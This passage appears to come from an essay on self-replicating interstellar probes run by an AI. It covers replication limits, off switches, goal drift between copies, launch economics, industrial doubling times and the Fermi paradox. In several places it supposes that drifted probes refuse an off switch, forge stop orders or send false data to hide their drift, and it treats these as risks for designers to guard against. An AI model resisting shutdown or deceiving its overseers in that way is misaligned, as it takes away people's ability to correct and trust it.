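The simplest precaution is to build fewer machines that can reproduce. In Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012), each factory launches about ten full probes and explores the other stars around it with sterile ones, which have no equipment for building a factory. Only unusually interesting systems get another full probe. Barlow estimates that this would reduce full replications about a thousandfold. Because sterility is a limit of the hardware, a sterile probe whose goal has drifted can do local damage but can't multiply unless it builds the missing equipment.

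Ellery has proposed limiting how many generations a self-replicating machine can produce, modelling the limit on the caps on human chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. In the design described in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, a row of blank memory cells precedes the machine's instructions. The copier always skips the first cell, so each generation has one blank fewer than its parent. Once the blanks run out, each further copy loses part of the instructions.

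A limit on generations controls how far the machines spread better than it controls how many there are. Human cells have a similar limit and can divide about 40 to 60 times. If every machine made two copies and the line stopped after 40 generations, one seed could still have 2.2 trillion descendants, several times the number of stars in the galaxy. Barlow expects a full exploration of the galaxy to take about 1,000 generations, so a limit high enough to allow it would also need a cap on the copies each factory makes. Selection also works against any such limit, because a line that loses it through a fault keeps reproducing after all the others have stopped.

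Copies could check one another, for instance by setting each other test problems and comparing the answers. This would work best within one planetary system, because a question and answer between stars ten light years apart takes 20 years. Copies with the same flaw would approve each other's mistakes, and if most copies had drifted, they might change the one that hadn't to match them.

An off switch could stop a line of probes that had passed all these checks. Ellery is not convinced that runaway replication is a realistic danger, but he wants engineers to work out how to prevent it before they build such machines. Planning first makes sense because engineers can reach a probe after launch only by signal, and the signal works only if the probe accepts it. A probe whose goal has changed may refuse to install an off switch at that point.

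Barlow would make stopping the default. Every 100 years, the colonies nearest Earth would ask, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years passed without a yes, they would tell the rest of the network to build no more self-replicating probes. This would work even if humanity had died out or lost interest.

The order could catch up with Barlow's probes because they are slow. They travel at a hundredth of the speed of light and stop to build factories, so the edge of the explored region would move less than 1 per cent farther out while a signal from Earth was on its way there. If the edge were moving outward at half the speed of light, its distance from Earth would double before the order arrived.

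The switch could also do harm. Barlow warns that a channel for software updates would expose the colonies to viruses. A channel for stop orders has a similar weakness, because a single copy whose goals had drifted could learn to forge the order and shut down every copy that still had the original goals.

Chen and colleagues advise against code that disables a probe when it stops recognising other probes as its own kind. They argue that linking recognition to feeding makes a single fault more likely to affect both and produce predators that eat only the original probes. The population would then stop growing exponentially, which they count as a failure. An AI that cares about exploration should see this differently, because the original probes can survive predators that depend on them. In Chen and colleagues' equations, the disabling code protects the original probes if it makes predators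 break down faster than they can multiply on ordinary material.

### Two copies, one goal

Goal drift is easy to confuse with honest disagreement. Suppose two copies of the AI, at stars six light years apart, both want to find life, and each has one probe ready to launch. Both start out giving star X and star Y a 50 per cent chance of having life. The first copy then detects a gas at X that is four times as likely with life as without it, and raises its estimate for X to 80 per cent. The second finds evidence at Y that is three times as likely with life as without it, and raises its estimate for Y to 75 per cent. The first copy now wants to visit X next and the second wants to visit Y, although they still have the same goal.

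Neither copy has malfunctioned. If they exchange their data, six years later both will put X at 80 per cent and Y at 75, and both will rank X first. Until then they are two agents, because neither can act on what the other knows, but they can still be one for any decision that can wait six years. Hippke asks of minds that merge through constant communication, "Is it one? Is it many?", and suggests that the distinction may become less useful. It is still useful for these two copies, though whether they count as one or two depends on how soon a decision is needed.

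The copies don't always need to wait. If they prefer different stars and each launches a probe at once, the probes visit both, which is what a single mind with all the evidence would probably have chosen. But if both copies had seen only the gas at X, both would send their probes there, and one journey would be largely wasted. Identical copies therefore need to agree on a rule before they part, such as each exploring the stars on its own side.

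Copies can also use the data they exchange to test for drift. Two copies that started with the same beliefs, reason the same way and share all their evidence should reach the same probabilities. If they do but still want to visit different stars, their goals have probably diverged. A copy whose goals have drifted could hide this by sending false data, so the others would have to check some of its observations with their own telescopes.

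## When building copies pays

Even an AI that fully trusted its copies would have to decide whether they were worth building. The usual economic case for self-replicating probes is that the sender pays only for the first, because each probe builds its copies from material it finds on the way.

### The price of the first probe

Tipler made this argument in 1980. If every probe is launched from home, exploring ten times as many stars costs roughly ten times as much. With self-replicating probes, the sender has to launch only enough to be sure that one will copy itself at another star (Centauri Dreams, *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026).

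Tipler estimated the cost of an interstellar probe in his reply to critics in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters published in Physics Today in 1982. He assumed a 1,000-ton payload travelling at 30 kilometres a second, with fuel that cost as much as petrol and accounted for most of the expense. The probe would cost about $3 billion if launched from the outer Solar System and $30 billion from the Earth's surface. It would take about 42,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star.

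These prices look too low. In the cheaper case, Tipler's rocket weighs 10,000 times as much with fuel as without. A chemical rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second would have to weigh about 600,000 times as much with fuel to speed up by 30 kilometres a second and then slow down by the same amount. That would raise the price to around $180 billion, unless planets or sails provided some of the change in speed.

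Tipler estimated that a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cost $100 trillion. He expected this to fall to $100 billion over 400 years if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages. The astronomer Frank Drake objected that such a launch would take as much energy as the United States produced in 100 years, and that people would rather spend it on improving their own planet. Tipler answered that the energy would come from fusion explosions rather than from power stations on Earth.

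Another critic, Michael Gerver, pointed out that people hesitate to spend $30 billion even on research that pays off within 20 years. An AI with an open-ended goal might be more patient, but its patience would not help if it needed impatient people to pay for the launch.

### Where copying breaks even

Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, turned the argument into a simple rule. Let Q be the cost of a self-replicating probe, q the cost of a simple one, and n the number of stars each simple probe visits. Copying is cheaper when:

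number of stars > n × Q ÷ q

They expected a self-replicating probe to cost between 100 and 1,000 times as much as a simple one. At 1,000 times the cost, self-replicating probes are cheaper only for exploring more than 1,000 stars if each simple probe visits one star, or more than 10,000 if each visits ten.

The rule leaves out failure and delay. Suppose a simple probe has an 80 per cent chance of reporting back, while a self-replicating probe has a 40 per cent chance of starting a line of copies that visits every target. The break-even point doubles, from 1,000 stars to 2,000. If the copies' reports also arrive 1,000 years later on average, and the AI values a report 0.1 per cent less for each year of delay, each report is worth 37 per cent as much as one from a simple probe. The break-even point then rises to about 5,400 stars. At 3 per cent a year, a report delayed by 1,000 years keeps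 less than a trillionth of its value, and the break-even point exceeds the number of stars in the galaxy.

Copying can still save time on a large programme. Valdes and Freitas assumed that the sender launches one simple probe every ten years, so launching 1,000 takes 10,000 years, while self-copying probes multiply in the meantime. They calculated that simple probes return information faster for searches of up to about 1,000 stars, which reach about 100 light years from home. Beyond about a million stars, copying is faster even if each simple probe can keep travelling from star to star indefinitely.

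An AI that wants to study the 50 nearest planetary systems therefore has little economic reason to build self-replicating probes, unless they cost nearly the same as simple ones. Kowald thinks they could, because a probe that made its own equipment on arrival would already be almost able to copy itself. That is doubtful, because such a probe could bring the parts that are hardest to make locally, such as chips, from home, while a self-replicating probe would have to make them for its copies.

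The same calculation applies within the Solar System. Borgue and Hein compared launching one partly self-replicating probe with launching several ordinary ones. The self-replicating probe is heavier, so the first one costs more to launch, but each copy needs only 23 kilograms of parts from Earth. If the self-replicating probe weighs 70 kilograms and an ordinary one weighs, say, 40, copying saves launch mass once there are two copies, or three probes in total. Borgue and Hein warn that higher development costs could reduce the savings.

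### A factory for simple probes

A middle option is a factory that mass-produces probes that cannot copy themselves. Suppose a simple probe costs one unit of money when bought individually, a factory near home costs 200 units and then makes each probe for 0.2 units, and a self-replicating probe costs 1,000 units.

| Stars to visit | Separate simple probes | Home factory and its probes | One self-replicating probe |
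|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 220 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,200 | 1,000 |

The factory is the cheapest option between 250 and 4,000 stars, so self-replication pays only above 4,000 stars, rather than above 1,000 as it would without the factory. A factory in the Solar System could also get chips from Earth, and the AI would not have to worry about its probes multiplying out of control.

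Distance is the main drawback, because every probe has to make the whole journey from home. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* calculates that a fleet of eight probes, each with eight sub-probes, would take 2 per cent of the age of the universe to explore about 4 per cent of the galaxy, even if none of them failed. A larger fleet would be faster but cost more.

Putting a factory at each star would shorten the journeys, but somebody would have to pay for every factory unless the factories could copy themselves. Barlow proposes reducing the cargo by sending a "slow assembler" to make components for the full factory on site. Valdes and Freitas suggest probes that explore several stars before copying themselves, so an AI could wait until it found a star with suitable material.

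### Why replication time matters more than the seed

Once machines copy themselves, a faster design soon makes up for a smaller start:

mass of machines = seed mass × 2^(time ÷ replication time)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year overtakes a 1,000-tonne seed that doubles every two years in less than seven years. After 20 years, the small seed has grown to about 105 million tonnes and the large one to about one million. Starting with ten times as much machinery gives a lead of only 3.3 replication times. An AI should therefore accept a much heavier seed if the extra equipment makes the seed copy itself noticeably faster and the growth can continue for long enough.

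The growth can't continue forever. A factory might run out of vitamins or accessible metal, and even one with complete closure would eventually run out of energy. Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. Based on figures from Carl Shulman's blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018), the sunlight reaching Earth provides about 9,000 times as much, and the Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times as much. An industry that started at humanity's present energy use and doubled every year would need all the sunlight reaching Earth after 13 years and the Sun's entire output after 44.

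After that, the industry could grow only by reaching other stars, and travel speed would limit its growth however fast its factories copied themselves. Doubling the travel time brings at most about eight times as many stars within reach, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

### How fast industry could double

Researchers have estimated how long a whole industry on Earth would take to replicate itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, estimates that in the first factories where robots did all the work, a dollar's worth of machines and buildings would take about a year to produce another dollar's worth.

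Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, got a similar result from official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. Other tables show how much equipment each industry has. Binder used a method of von Neumann's to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest if all output went into building more of them. For a single industry, the sum would be:

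growth rate = (new equipment made each year ÷ existing equipment) − share that wears out each year

Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories need workers and because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Binder assumes that AI can do all the human work involved. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would then pay for itself in six weeks.

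The estimates depend on the assumptions. The case with expensive robots comes from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), and the fastest case comes from *Part 3*.

| Assumption | Time for industry to double |
|---|---|
| All output goes into growth, using 2017 methods | About 1 year |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| Industry stops burning fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
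| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and equipment runs no longer than it does now | Just over 2 years |
| Producers adapt their methods to robots and rapid growth | 4 to 8 months |

These rates apply to an economy already full of robots and heavy industry. Getting there would take several years, because today's economy makes few autonomous robots. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that investing more at the start makes the growth come sooner but does not change its long-run rate.

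A reader of Part 1 objected that advanced chip factories might be too complex to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment required, but he had not studied the problem in detail. Another reader asked who would want so many goods. Demand could well limit an economy that serves people, but an AI with an open-ended goal of exploring could always use more telescopes and probes. In an introduction to Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a third critic wrote that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

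Production figures show how far away this is. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, was doubling about every eight years.

The world's supply of precision gearboxes would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate leaves out robots that build robots, which could speed up production later.

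An AI at another star is unlikely to match Binder's doubling times. He studied an industry with air, water and hundreds of kinds of supplier, while a seed on an asteroid has only what it brings or makes. The earlier designs for self-contained factories had doubling times ranging from one year to 500 years.

### Leaving now or later

A slow probe launched today might arrive after a faster one launched centuries later. Suppose a journey takes 1,000 years at today's speed, and the speed available at launch doubles every 100 years. If an AI waits 279 years to leave, the journey takes only 144 years, so it arrives about 423 years from now instead of 1,000.

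Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it cuts the journey by more than a year. If speeds keep doubling at a steady rate, the best time to leave is when:

journey time = doubling time ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 × doubling time

The formula assumes that progress continues, which is far from certain. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is still the fastest spacecraft leaving the Solar System. An AI that expected no improvement would have no reason to wait. If it expected some but didn't know how much, it could send a slow probe to one star and keep other targets for faster probes. It could also transmit software updates to the slow probe during the journey, but it couldn't upgrade the engine that way.

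Growth at home is another reason to wait. If the AI's factories double every year, launching a tonne of machinery now leaves it with about 1,000 tonnes less in ten years. Once the factories begin to run short of energy or metal, they grow more slowly, so the AI gives up much less by launching a tonne.

### Does discounting stop expansion?

An agent discounts the future if it values a later benefit less than the same benefit now. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit worth 100 units in a century is worth about 5 today. This looks like a strong reason never to build probes whose discoveries will arrive in the distant future.

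Shulman argues that a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could be a worthwhile investment of energy even at present interest rates, because he estimates that a year's sunlight on a planet like the Earth carries about a million times the energy needed for the mission. At a hundredth of light speed, the investment would be worthwhile only with low interest rates or very fast construction.

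The sender also has to receive the benefits. Shulman notes that if the new factories keep or sell their discoveries, whoever paid for the first probe may gain little more than everyone else. This matters less to an AI that wants the discoveries to be made, wherever that happens, but copies whose goals had drifted might never make them.

Bostrom makes a different point, about probes launched in the distant future. Discounting reduces the present value of what such a probe will find, but it also reduces the present cost of launching it. Let r be the discount rate, t the years until launch, and d the years from launch to payoff:

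present value ÷ present cost = (value × e^(−r(t + d))) ÷ (cost × e^(−rt)) = (value ÷ cost) × e^(−rd)

The launch date, t, cancels out. Suppose a probe costs 1 unit and brings a benefit worth 10 units 100 years after launch. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the benefit is worth 3.7 times the cost, so the AI should launch the probe. At 3 per cent, the benefit is worth half the cost, so the AI should not. This holds whether the launch is tomorrow or 100 million years from now.

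Discounting can therefore keep an AI from starting to expand, but it gives the AI no reason to stop later if each new probe takes the same resources to build and brings the same benefit after the same delay. The AI could still stop for other reasons, such as reaching stars with less useful material or finding that rivals have already taken the material.

### Computing at home instead

The energy and metal used for a probe could instead build and run computers at home. Accelerating a 25-kilogram probe to a tenth of light speed takes enough energy to run its 500-watt computer at home for about 700,000 years.

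The better use depends on what the AI wants to know. An AI that wants better explanations of data it already has would probably prefer the 700,000 years of computing. If it wants to know whether a distant ocean is salty, more thinking may improve its guess, but only an observation can settle the question.

That launch also takes a smaller share of the AI's energy as its industry grows. The Sun gives off enough energy for the launch in about 30 trillionths of a second, so an AI that had already captured much of the Sun's light would use only a tiny fraction of its supply.

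### Data centres in orbit

Orbital data centres, groups of solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips, are the nearest real test of moving AI hardware off Earth. Google plans to launch two test satellites in 2027 for its version, Project Suncatcher. The start-up Starcloud launched its first satellite in November 2025 and trained a language model on it the next month, according to SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing*. Starcloud planned a satellite of about 100 kilowatts for late 2026 and expected it to be the first to earn more than it cost to build and launch.

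SpaceX has a far larger plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, for permission to launch up to a million satellites. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX told the FCC that the system would cost less and do less environmental harm than data centres on the ground. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX argues that space offers abundant sunlight and lets computers radiate their heat away.

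A rough calculation shows why launch prices matter so much. Binder estimates that a server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000, and such a server weighs around 130 kilograms. In 2025 SpaceX charged about $6,500 a kilogram to launch small satellites on a shared rocket, so launching the server alone would have cost about $845,000, or three times its price. Solar panels, radiators and the rest of the satellite would add to that.

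Google's researchers estimated in 2025 that launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching the server would cost $26,000. They calculated that launching and running a data centre in orbit might then cost roughly as much per kilowatt as electricity alone costs a data centre on Earth.

SpaceX is relying on its Starship rocket to lower prices. SpaceWar reported that Starship had made 11 test flights by January 2026 but had never carried a paying customer's cargo. The FCC normally requires a company to launch half its satellites within six years, which would mean about 230 a day for a million satellites. SpaceX asked for an exemption. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, urged the FCC to reject the plan as "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

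If these projects succeed, they will show that AI can run cheaply in space on hardware from Earth. An AI that wanted to explore would have a cheaper way to leave Earth, but it would still need factories there to make its computers.

### Permission to leave

An AI that wanted to launch a probe today would need people to provide the money, build the spacecraft and sell it a place on a rocket. Even SpaceX, which has its own rockets, needs the FCC's approval for its data centres, as IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* notes. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration also has to license the launch. The law generally treats an AI as property, so a person or company would have to apply on its behalf.

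A state would also have to accept responsibility for the project, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their companies and citizens do in space. Governments must authorise and continually supervise these activities, and must avoid harmful contamination of other worlds.

The space agency in the imaginary mission could obtain all these permissions before launch. Supervising the AI afterwards would be much harder, because each exchange of messages takes 20 years. If the AI built a second probe from an asteroid, nobody would have launched that probe from Earth, and it is unclear under the treaty which state would have to authorise its departure.

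## How far probes would spread, and why none have been seen

Once a probe built from an asteroid has left for another star, its copies can go on to further stars without anyone's permission. If every generation launches more probes, the edge of the explored region moves outward as a wave. The wave's speed is easy to calculate, but explaining why no wave seems to have reached the Solar System is much harder. That explanation would help predict whether a capable AI would build self-replicating probes at all.

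### The speed of the wave

Suppose each probe flies 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 100 years, and then spends 400 years building and launching copies. The wave moves 10 light years every 500 years, or at 2 per cent of the speed of light, and crosses the galaxy's 100,000 light years in 5 million years. The general formula is:

speed of the wave = length of hop ÷ (flight time + building time)

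| Assumptions | Years for each hop | Years to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | 5 million |
| Probes fly twice as fast | 450 | 4.5 million |
| Building takes half as long | 300 | 3 million |
| Hops are twice as long | 600 | 3 million |
| Barlow's probes: 100 light years at a hundredth of light speed, then 1,000 years of building | 11,000 | 11 million |

In the first case, building takes up four-fifths of the time, so faster engines help very little. Even at almost the speed of light, the crossing would take 4.1 million years. Longer hops help as much as faster building because the probes stop less often. Barlow's probes spend most of their time in flight, so speed matters most for them. Doubling it would cut the crossing to 6 million years.

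The astronomer Michael Hart made a similar calculation in 1975. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he found that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years without stopping, or 2 million years with stops to establish colonies. Ellery assumes that probes need only a few years to copy themselves and estimates about a million years.

Tipler's far more cautious limit of 300 million years corresponds to a wave of probes moving at about 100 kilometres a second, including stops. At the 30 kilometres a second he assumed when estimating costs, the crossing would take a billion years even without stops. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, so there has been time for that too. Centauri Dreams cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that a wave moving at roughly Voyager's speed could reach every star within 2 billion years.

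### When the wave dies out

All these figures assume that the wave keeps going. That requires each probe to leave, on average, more than one working successor that can also reproduce.

Suppose every factory launches two probes, and each probe has a 40 per cent chance of reaching a new star and building a working factory. Each factory then produces an average of 0.8 successors, so the line of factories is certain to die out, after an average of five factories including the first. If the chance is 60 per cent, the average rises to 1.2 and the line can grow forever, but bad luck in the early generations will still end it 44 per cent of the time. Starting ten separate lines with that 60 per cent chance reduces the probability that all of them die out to about 1 in 3,300.

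Launching more probes makes up for a low success rate. If each factory launches ten, only slightly more than one in ten has to succeed for the number of factories to keep growing. However, the probes have to find stars that others haven't reached, and a shared fault could stop them all. If copying errors build up as Kowald expects, a line of factories that at first averages well over one successor each will eventually average less than one.

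Some models predict uneven spread. In one that Geoffrey Landis published in 1998, colonies have a limited range and some never start new ones, which can leave large regions empty. Barlow replies that his factories would stay in contact, detect the gaps and send more probes to fill them.

Ellery calculates that if each probe makes two copies in every generation, 24 generations produce 424 billion probes, about enough for every star in the galaxy. He argues that 24 generations are too few for probes to evolve into predators. But the calculation ignores distance. To cross the galaxy in 24 generations, probes would need to travel more than 4,000 light years per hop. With hops of 10 light years, the crossing would take 10,000 generations, so the probes would depend much more heavily on the error correction that Ellery also proposes.

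### Reaching other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose launching probes directly at every galaxy within reach, which would avoid long chains of copies. Two or three generations of probes could then reach nearly every star in those galaxies. They also propose taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They estimate this would take only 31 years, because each new collector would help power the work. The swarm would turn a third of the Sun's light into useful energy. Electromagnetic guns or lasers would launch the probes, which would carry rockets only for braking.

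| Braking engine | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times depend on the self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this figure partly by pointing to acorns, which can weigh one gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. But an acorn draws on soil, water and air, and an oak doesn't have to make computer chips. With a 500-tonne machine, roughly the mass of Freitas's seed, the fission launch would take 938 years of the swarm's output. With NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed, it would take about 190 years.

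The fission rocket also needs about a million kilograms at launch for every kilogram that arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their claim to be conservative is probably weakest on this point. The probes would have to keep working for millions of years or more. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation therefore shows that energy need not prevent travel between galaxies, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the probes.

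If the probes are possible, the absence of visitors is even harder to explain. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached ours by launching at half the speed of light two billion years ago. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models expansion across the whole universe using only three quantities: how often it starts, how fast it moves and when it could first have begun. Expansion at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if it had started more than about once per million galaxies. The model is deliberately simple and describes aggressive expansion, so we can infer little from it about explorers that stop.

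### Tipler's inference

Tipler argued that if other technological civilisations had arisen long ago, at least one would have built self-replicating probes, which would have reached the Solar System by now. He also assumed that no such probes are here, and concluded that no such civilisations exist. The puzzle of why none have been seen is usually called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked where everybody was.

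The argument assumes that capable explorers would replicate, which is what someone studying AI would want to find out. A person who was sure that old civilisations existed could instead conclude from the absence of probes that those civilisations don't or can't replicate. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, add that if a visit was probable but not certain, the absence of visitors doesn't logically prove that nobody exists. It can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how probable a visit was and how well people have looked.

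The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams, they called his approach solipsistic because it made humanity the only technological civilisation, although astronomy had repeatedly found nothing special about the Earth's position. They also argued that wise civilisations would refuse to build such probes. Ellery reports their estimate that there might otherwise be about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, which would consume the galaxy and then one another.

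That figure has the same flaw as Ellery's 24 generations. With hops of 10 light years, 150 generations reach only 1,500 light years from home, and the probes would run out of material long before there were 10⁴⁷ of them. But even a much slower runaway could still strip a planetary system.

Ellery sides with Tipler. He argues that humans are already developing self-replicating machines and have no reason to think themselves unusual, so other technological species would develop them too. He thinks designers could prevent runaway replication with error correction and limits on generations. The only reason he sees not to send probes is indifference to new information, and every civilisation would have to share that indifference to explain why none have been seen. He uses human progress as evidence about aliens, but humans have not yet built a self-replicating machine.

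### If no one is there

Barlow thinks a good answer is that no other probe-building civilisations exist, with "no objections except that it is uninteresting". Life might rarely begin, or might rarely produce a species that builds spacecraft. If so, an AI built by humans would find the galaxy unoccupied, and the missing probes would not be evidence of what a capable AI would choose, because no one has ever faced the choice.

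A more worrying explanation is that civilisations often arise but destroy themselves before they can spread. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that humanity might then be heading for the same fate. Michael Garrett has proposed that AI destroys civilisations before they settle more than one planet. This would explain the missing probes only if the AI also fails or stays at home, because an AI that outlived its makers could still have good reason to launch probes.

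Civilisations might also exist but not last long enough to visit many stars. Barlow calculates that if a new one arose somewhere in the galaxy every 1,000 years, each would have to keep exploring for about 460,000 years before a typical star could expect a visit. The probes he describes would stop when their makers fell silent, which would make short-lived civilisations even harder to find. If humans gave an AI the same rule and died out after 100,000 years, its probes would have explored only about 900 light years in each direction.

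### If replication is too hard

Perhaps others tried to build self-replicating probes and failed. Making chips might require too much industry to fit in a seed, or faults might build up faster than inspectors could remove them. An AI built by humans would face the same chemistry and physics. It could still explore with telescopes, simple probes and perhaps a travelling factory with a stock of chips, but its reach would be limited.

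Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest a different limit, that exponential growth may not be sustainable. Civilisations that grow too fast would collapse, while those that survive would expand slowly or not at all. Ellery objects that this describes settlers who move because their home is crowded, and that probes can explore without a growing population behind them. The objection is good for probes that take little from each system, but not for probes that keep multiplying wherever they land.

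### If explorers choose restraint

Sagan and Newman's explanation requires every capable civilisation to hold back, because one exception would start a wave of probes. If probes can cross between galaxies, civilisations in millions of other galaxies must also have held back. That seems very unlikely if each civilisation decides for itself.

But civilisations might not decide independently. Barlow notes that the first civilisation to explore the whole galaxy could control the growth of any that arose later. Its decision to keep the galaxy quiet could then bind all the others. But it would probably need machines near every star, including the Sun, to enforce that decision.

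The astrophysicist Sergey Popov offered another reason for restraint in 2026. According to Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Popov expects civilisations to hand more of their large decisions to AI, which would see no point in expanding across the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the goal, and that an AI that wants to observe distant planets or back up its knowledge has other reasons to send probes.

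If universal restraint explained why no probes have been seen, it would be strong evidence against the claim that capable explorers nearly always replicate. It would be weaker evidence that any particular AI would hold back. Other explorers might have done so because of values that evolved with them, or because someone stopped them, and an AI trained by humans might have neither reason.

### Quiet expansion

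Ivliev proposes that once civilisations have autonomous industry in space, sending probes becomes so cheap and useful that at least some of them will do it. He expects these civilisations to expand quietly, with small probes that use little power, hibernate for long periods and copy themselves only within limits.

In Ivliev's example, a civilisation launches about one 10-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years, one to each star system within 100 light years. At a hundredth of light speed, each probe has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about half a day. Each successful probe then makes two or three more from local material. Ivliev calculates that this would produce between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

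He describes this as well short of full self-replication, but his numbers seem to require full self-replication. If 10,000 probes each made three copies that couldn't reproduce, the total would be 40,000. To reach a million, the copies have to make working copies of their own for about four generations. They could use imported chips only if the first probes carried enough for all their descendants, and a 10-kilogram probe has no room for that many.

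A probe that stopped short of full replication would be easier to build and safer, but it would spread much less. Such a probe may be enough for an AI that wants to study the nearest few thousand star systems.

Ivliev thinks even quiet probes would probably have left something in the Solar System if an old civilisation had sent them from within range. He therefore concludes, like Tipler, that most likely no such civilisation arose near enough. But this inference is weaker if the probes are quieter, and he accepts that quiet expansion may be hard to distinguish from no expansion.

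### How little anyone has searched

The key observation in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, a 2007 restatement of Tipler's argument, is that aliens "are not obviously present" on Earth or in the Solar System, which is a much weaker claim than that no probe is here. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) argue that inferring that the universe is empty from the lack of observed probes is flawed, because people have barely searched. Ellery, who co-wrote the review, also acknowledges in his own papers that existing maps are too coarse to rule out probes.

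| Body | Resolution of existing maps, according to Vidal and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The Moon | 0.5 metres |
| Mars | 1 metre for 1% of the surface, 100 metres for the whole planet |
| Mercury | 250 metres |
| Ceres, in the asteroid belt | 410 metres |
| Venus | 1 kilometre |
| Moons of Uranus | About 10 kilometres |

A probe ten metres across would be about 20 pixels wide in images of the Moon but only a fortieth of a pixel in images of Ceres. Farther out, even a large mine could escape notice. Freitas's factory would dig up about 61 billion tonnes of rock in 500 years, enough to leave a pit ten kilometres square and 200 metres deep. In images of one of Uranus's moons, that pit would fill about one pixel.

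Software has picked out the Apollo 15 landing site in images of the Moon, but Vidal and colleagues say that nobody has yet searched the full set systematically. Telescope searches of some stable points near the Earth and Moon have found nothing, though they could have missed small or dark objects.

Asteroid mining might be hard to recognise even up close. Ellery expects its traces to look like the results of natural processes, so he suggests searching the Moon for unusual isotope ratios that nuclear reactors would have left behind.

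Astronomers can also examine objects that arrive from other stars. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues, 2025) finds no credible evidence that any of the three known at the time was artificial. It cites a forecast that the Rubin Observatory in Chile will find between 6 and 51 more in ten years. It also describes a radar team that was tracking a supposed near-Earth asteroid when its orbit changed abruptly. The object was Wind, a spacecraft launched from Earth, and the mistake might have lasted longer if Wind hadn't fired its engines.

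If probes are here but unnoticed, then capable explorers do replicate, or at least spread widely, and can do so without using up the resources they find. An AI built by humans might do the same, and its probes might be as hard for people to find as anyone else's.

### Unable or unwilling

Suppose 1,000 civilisations arose early enough for their probes to have reached the Solar System. Let a be the chance that a civilisation is able to build self-replicating probes, and b the chance that one with the ability would use it. If they all act independently, then:

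chance that no probes arrive = (1 − a × b)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance of seeing no probes is about 1 in 23,000 if a × b is 1 per cent and 37 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so their absence would be strong evidence against the first value but not the second. A value of 0.1 per cent could mean that every civilisation is able to send probes and one in 1,000 is willing, or that one in 1,000 is able and all of those are willing. The absence of probes is evidence only about the product, so it can't show whether civilisations are unable or unwilling to send them.

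Incomplete searching weakens even that conclusion. If people would have noticed only one visit in ten so far, a × b could be 1 per cent and there would still be a 37 per cent chance of having seen nothing. The number of civilisations is also unknown, and could have been 1,000 or zero.

A factory on Earth that copied itself from raw rock would show that self-replication is possible, whatever aliens have done. The absence of alien probes would then be stronger evidence that aliens are either absent or unwilling to send them, though it wouldn't show which. People would have to study a particular AI to learn whether it would be willing to send probes, because its training could give it motives that no other explorer has had.
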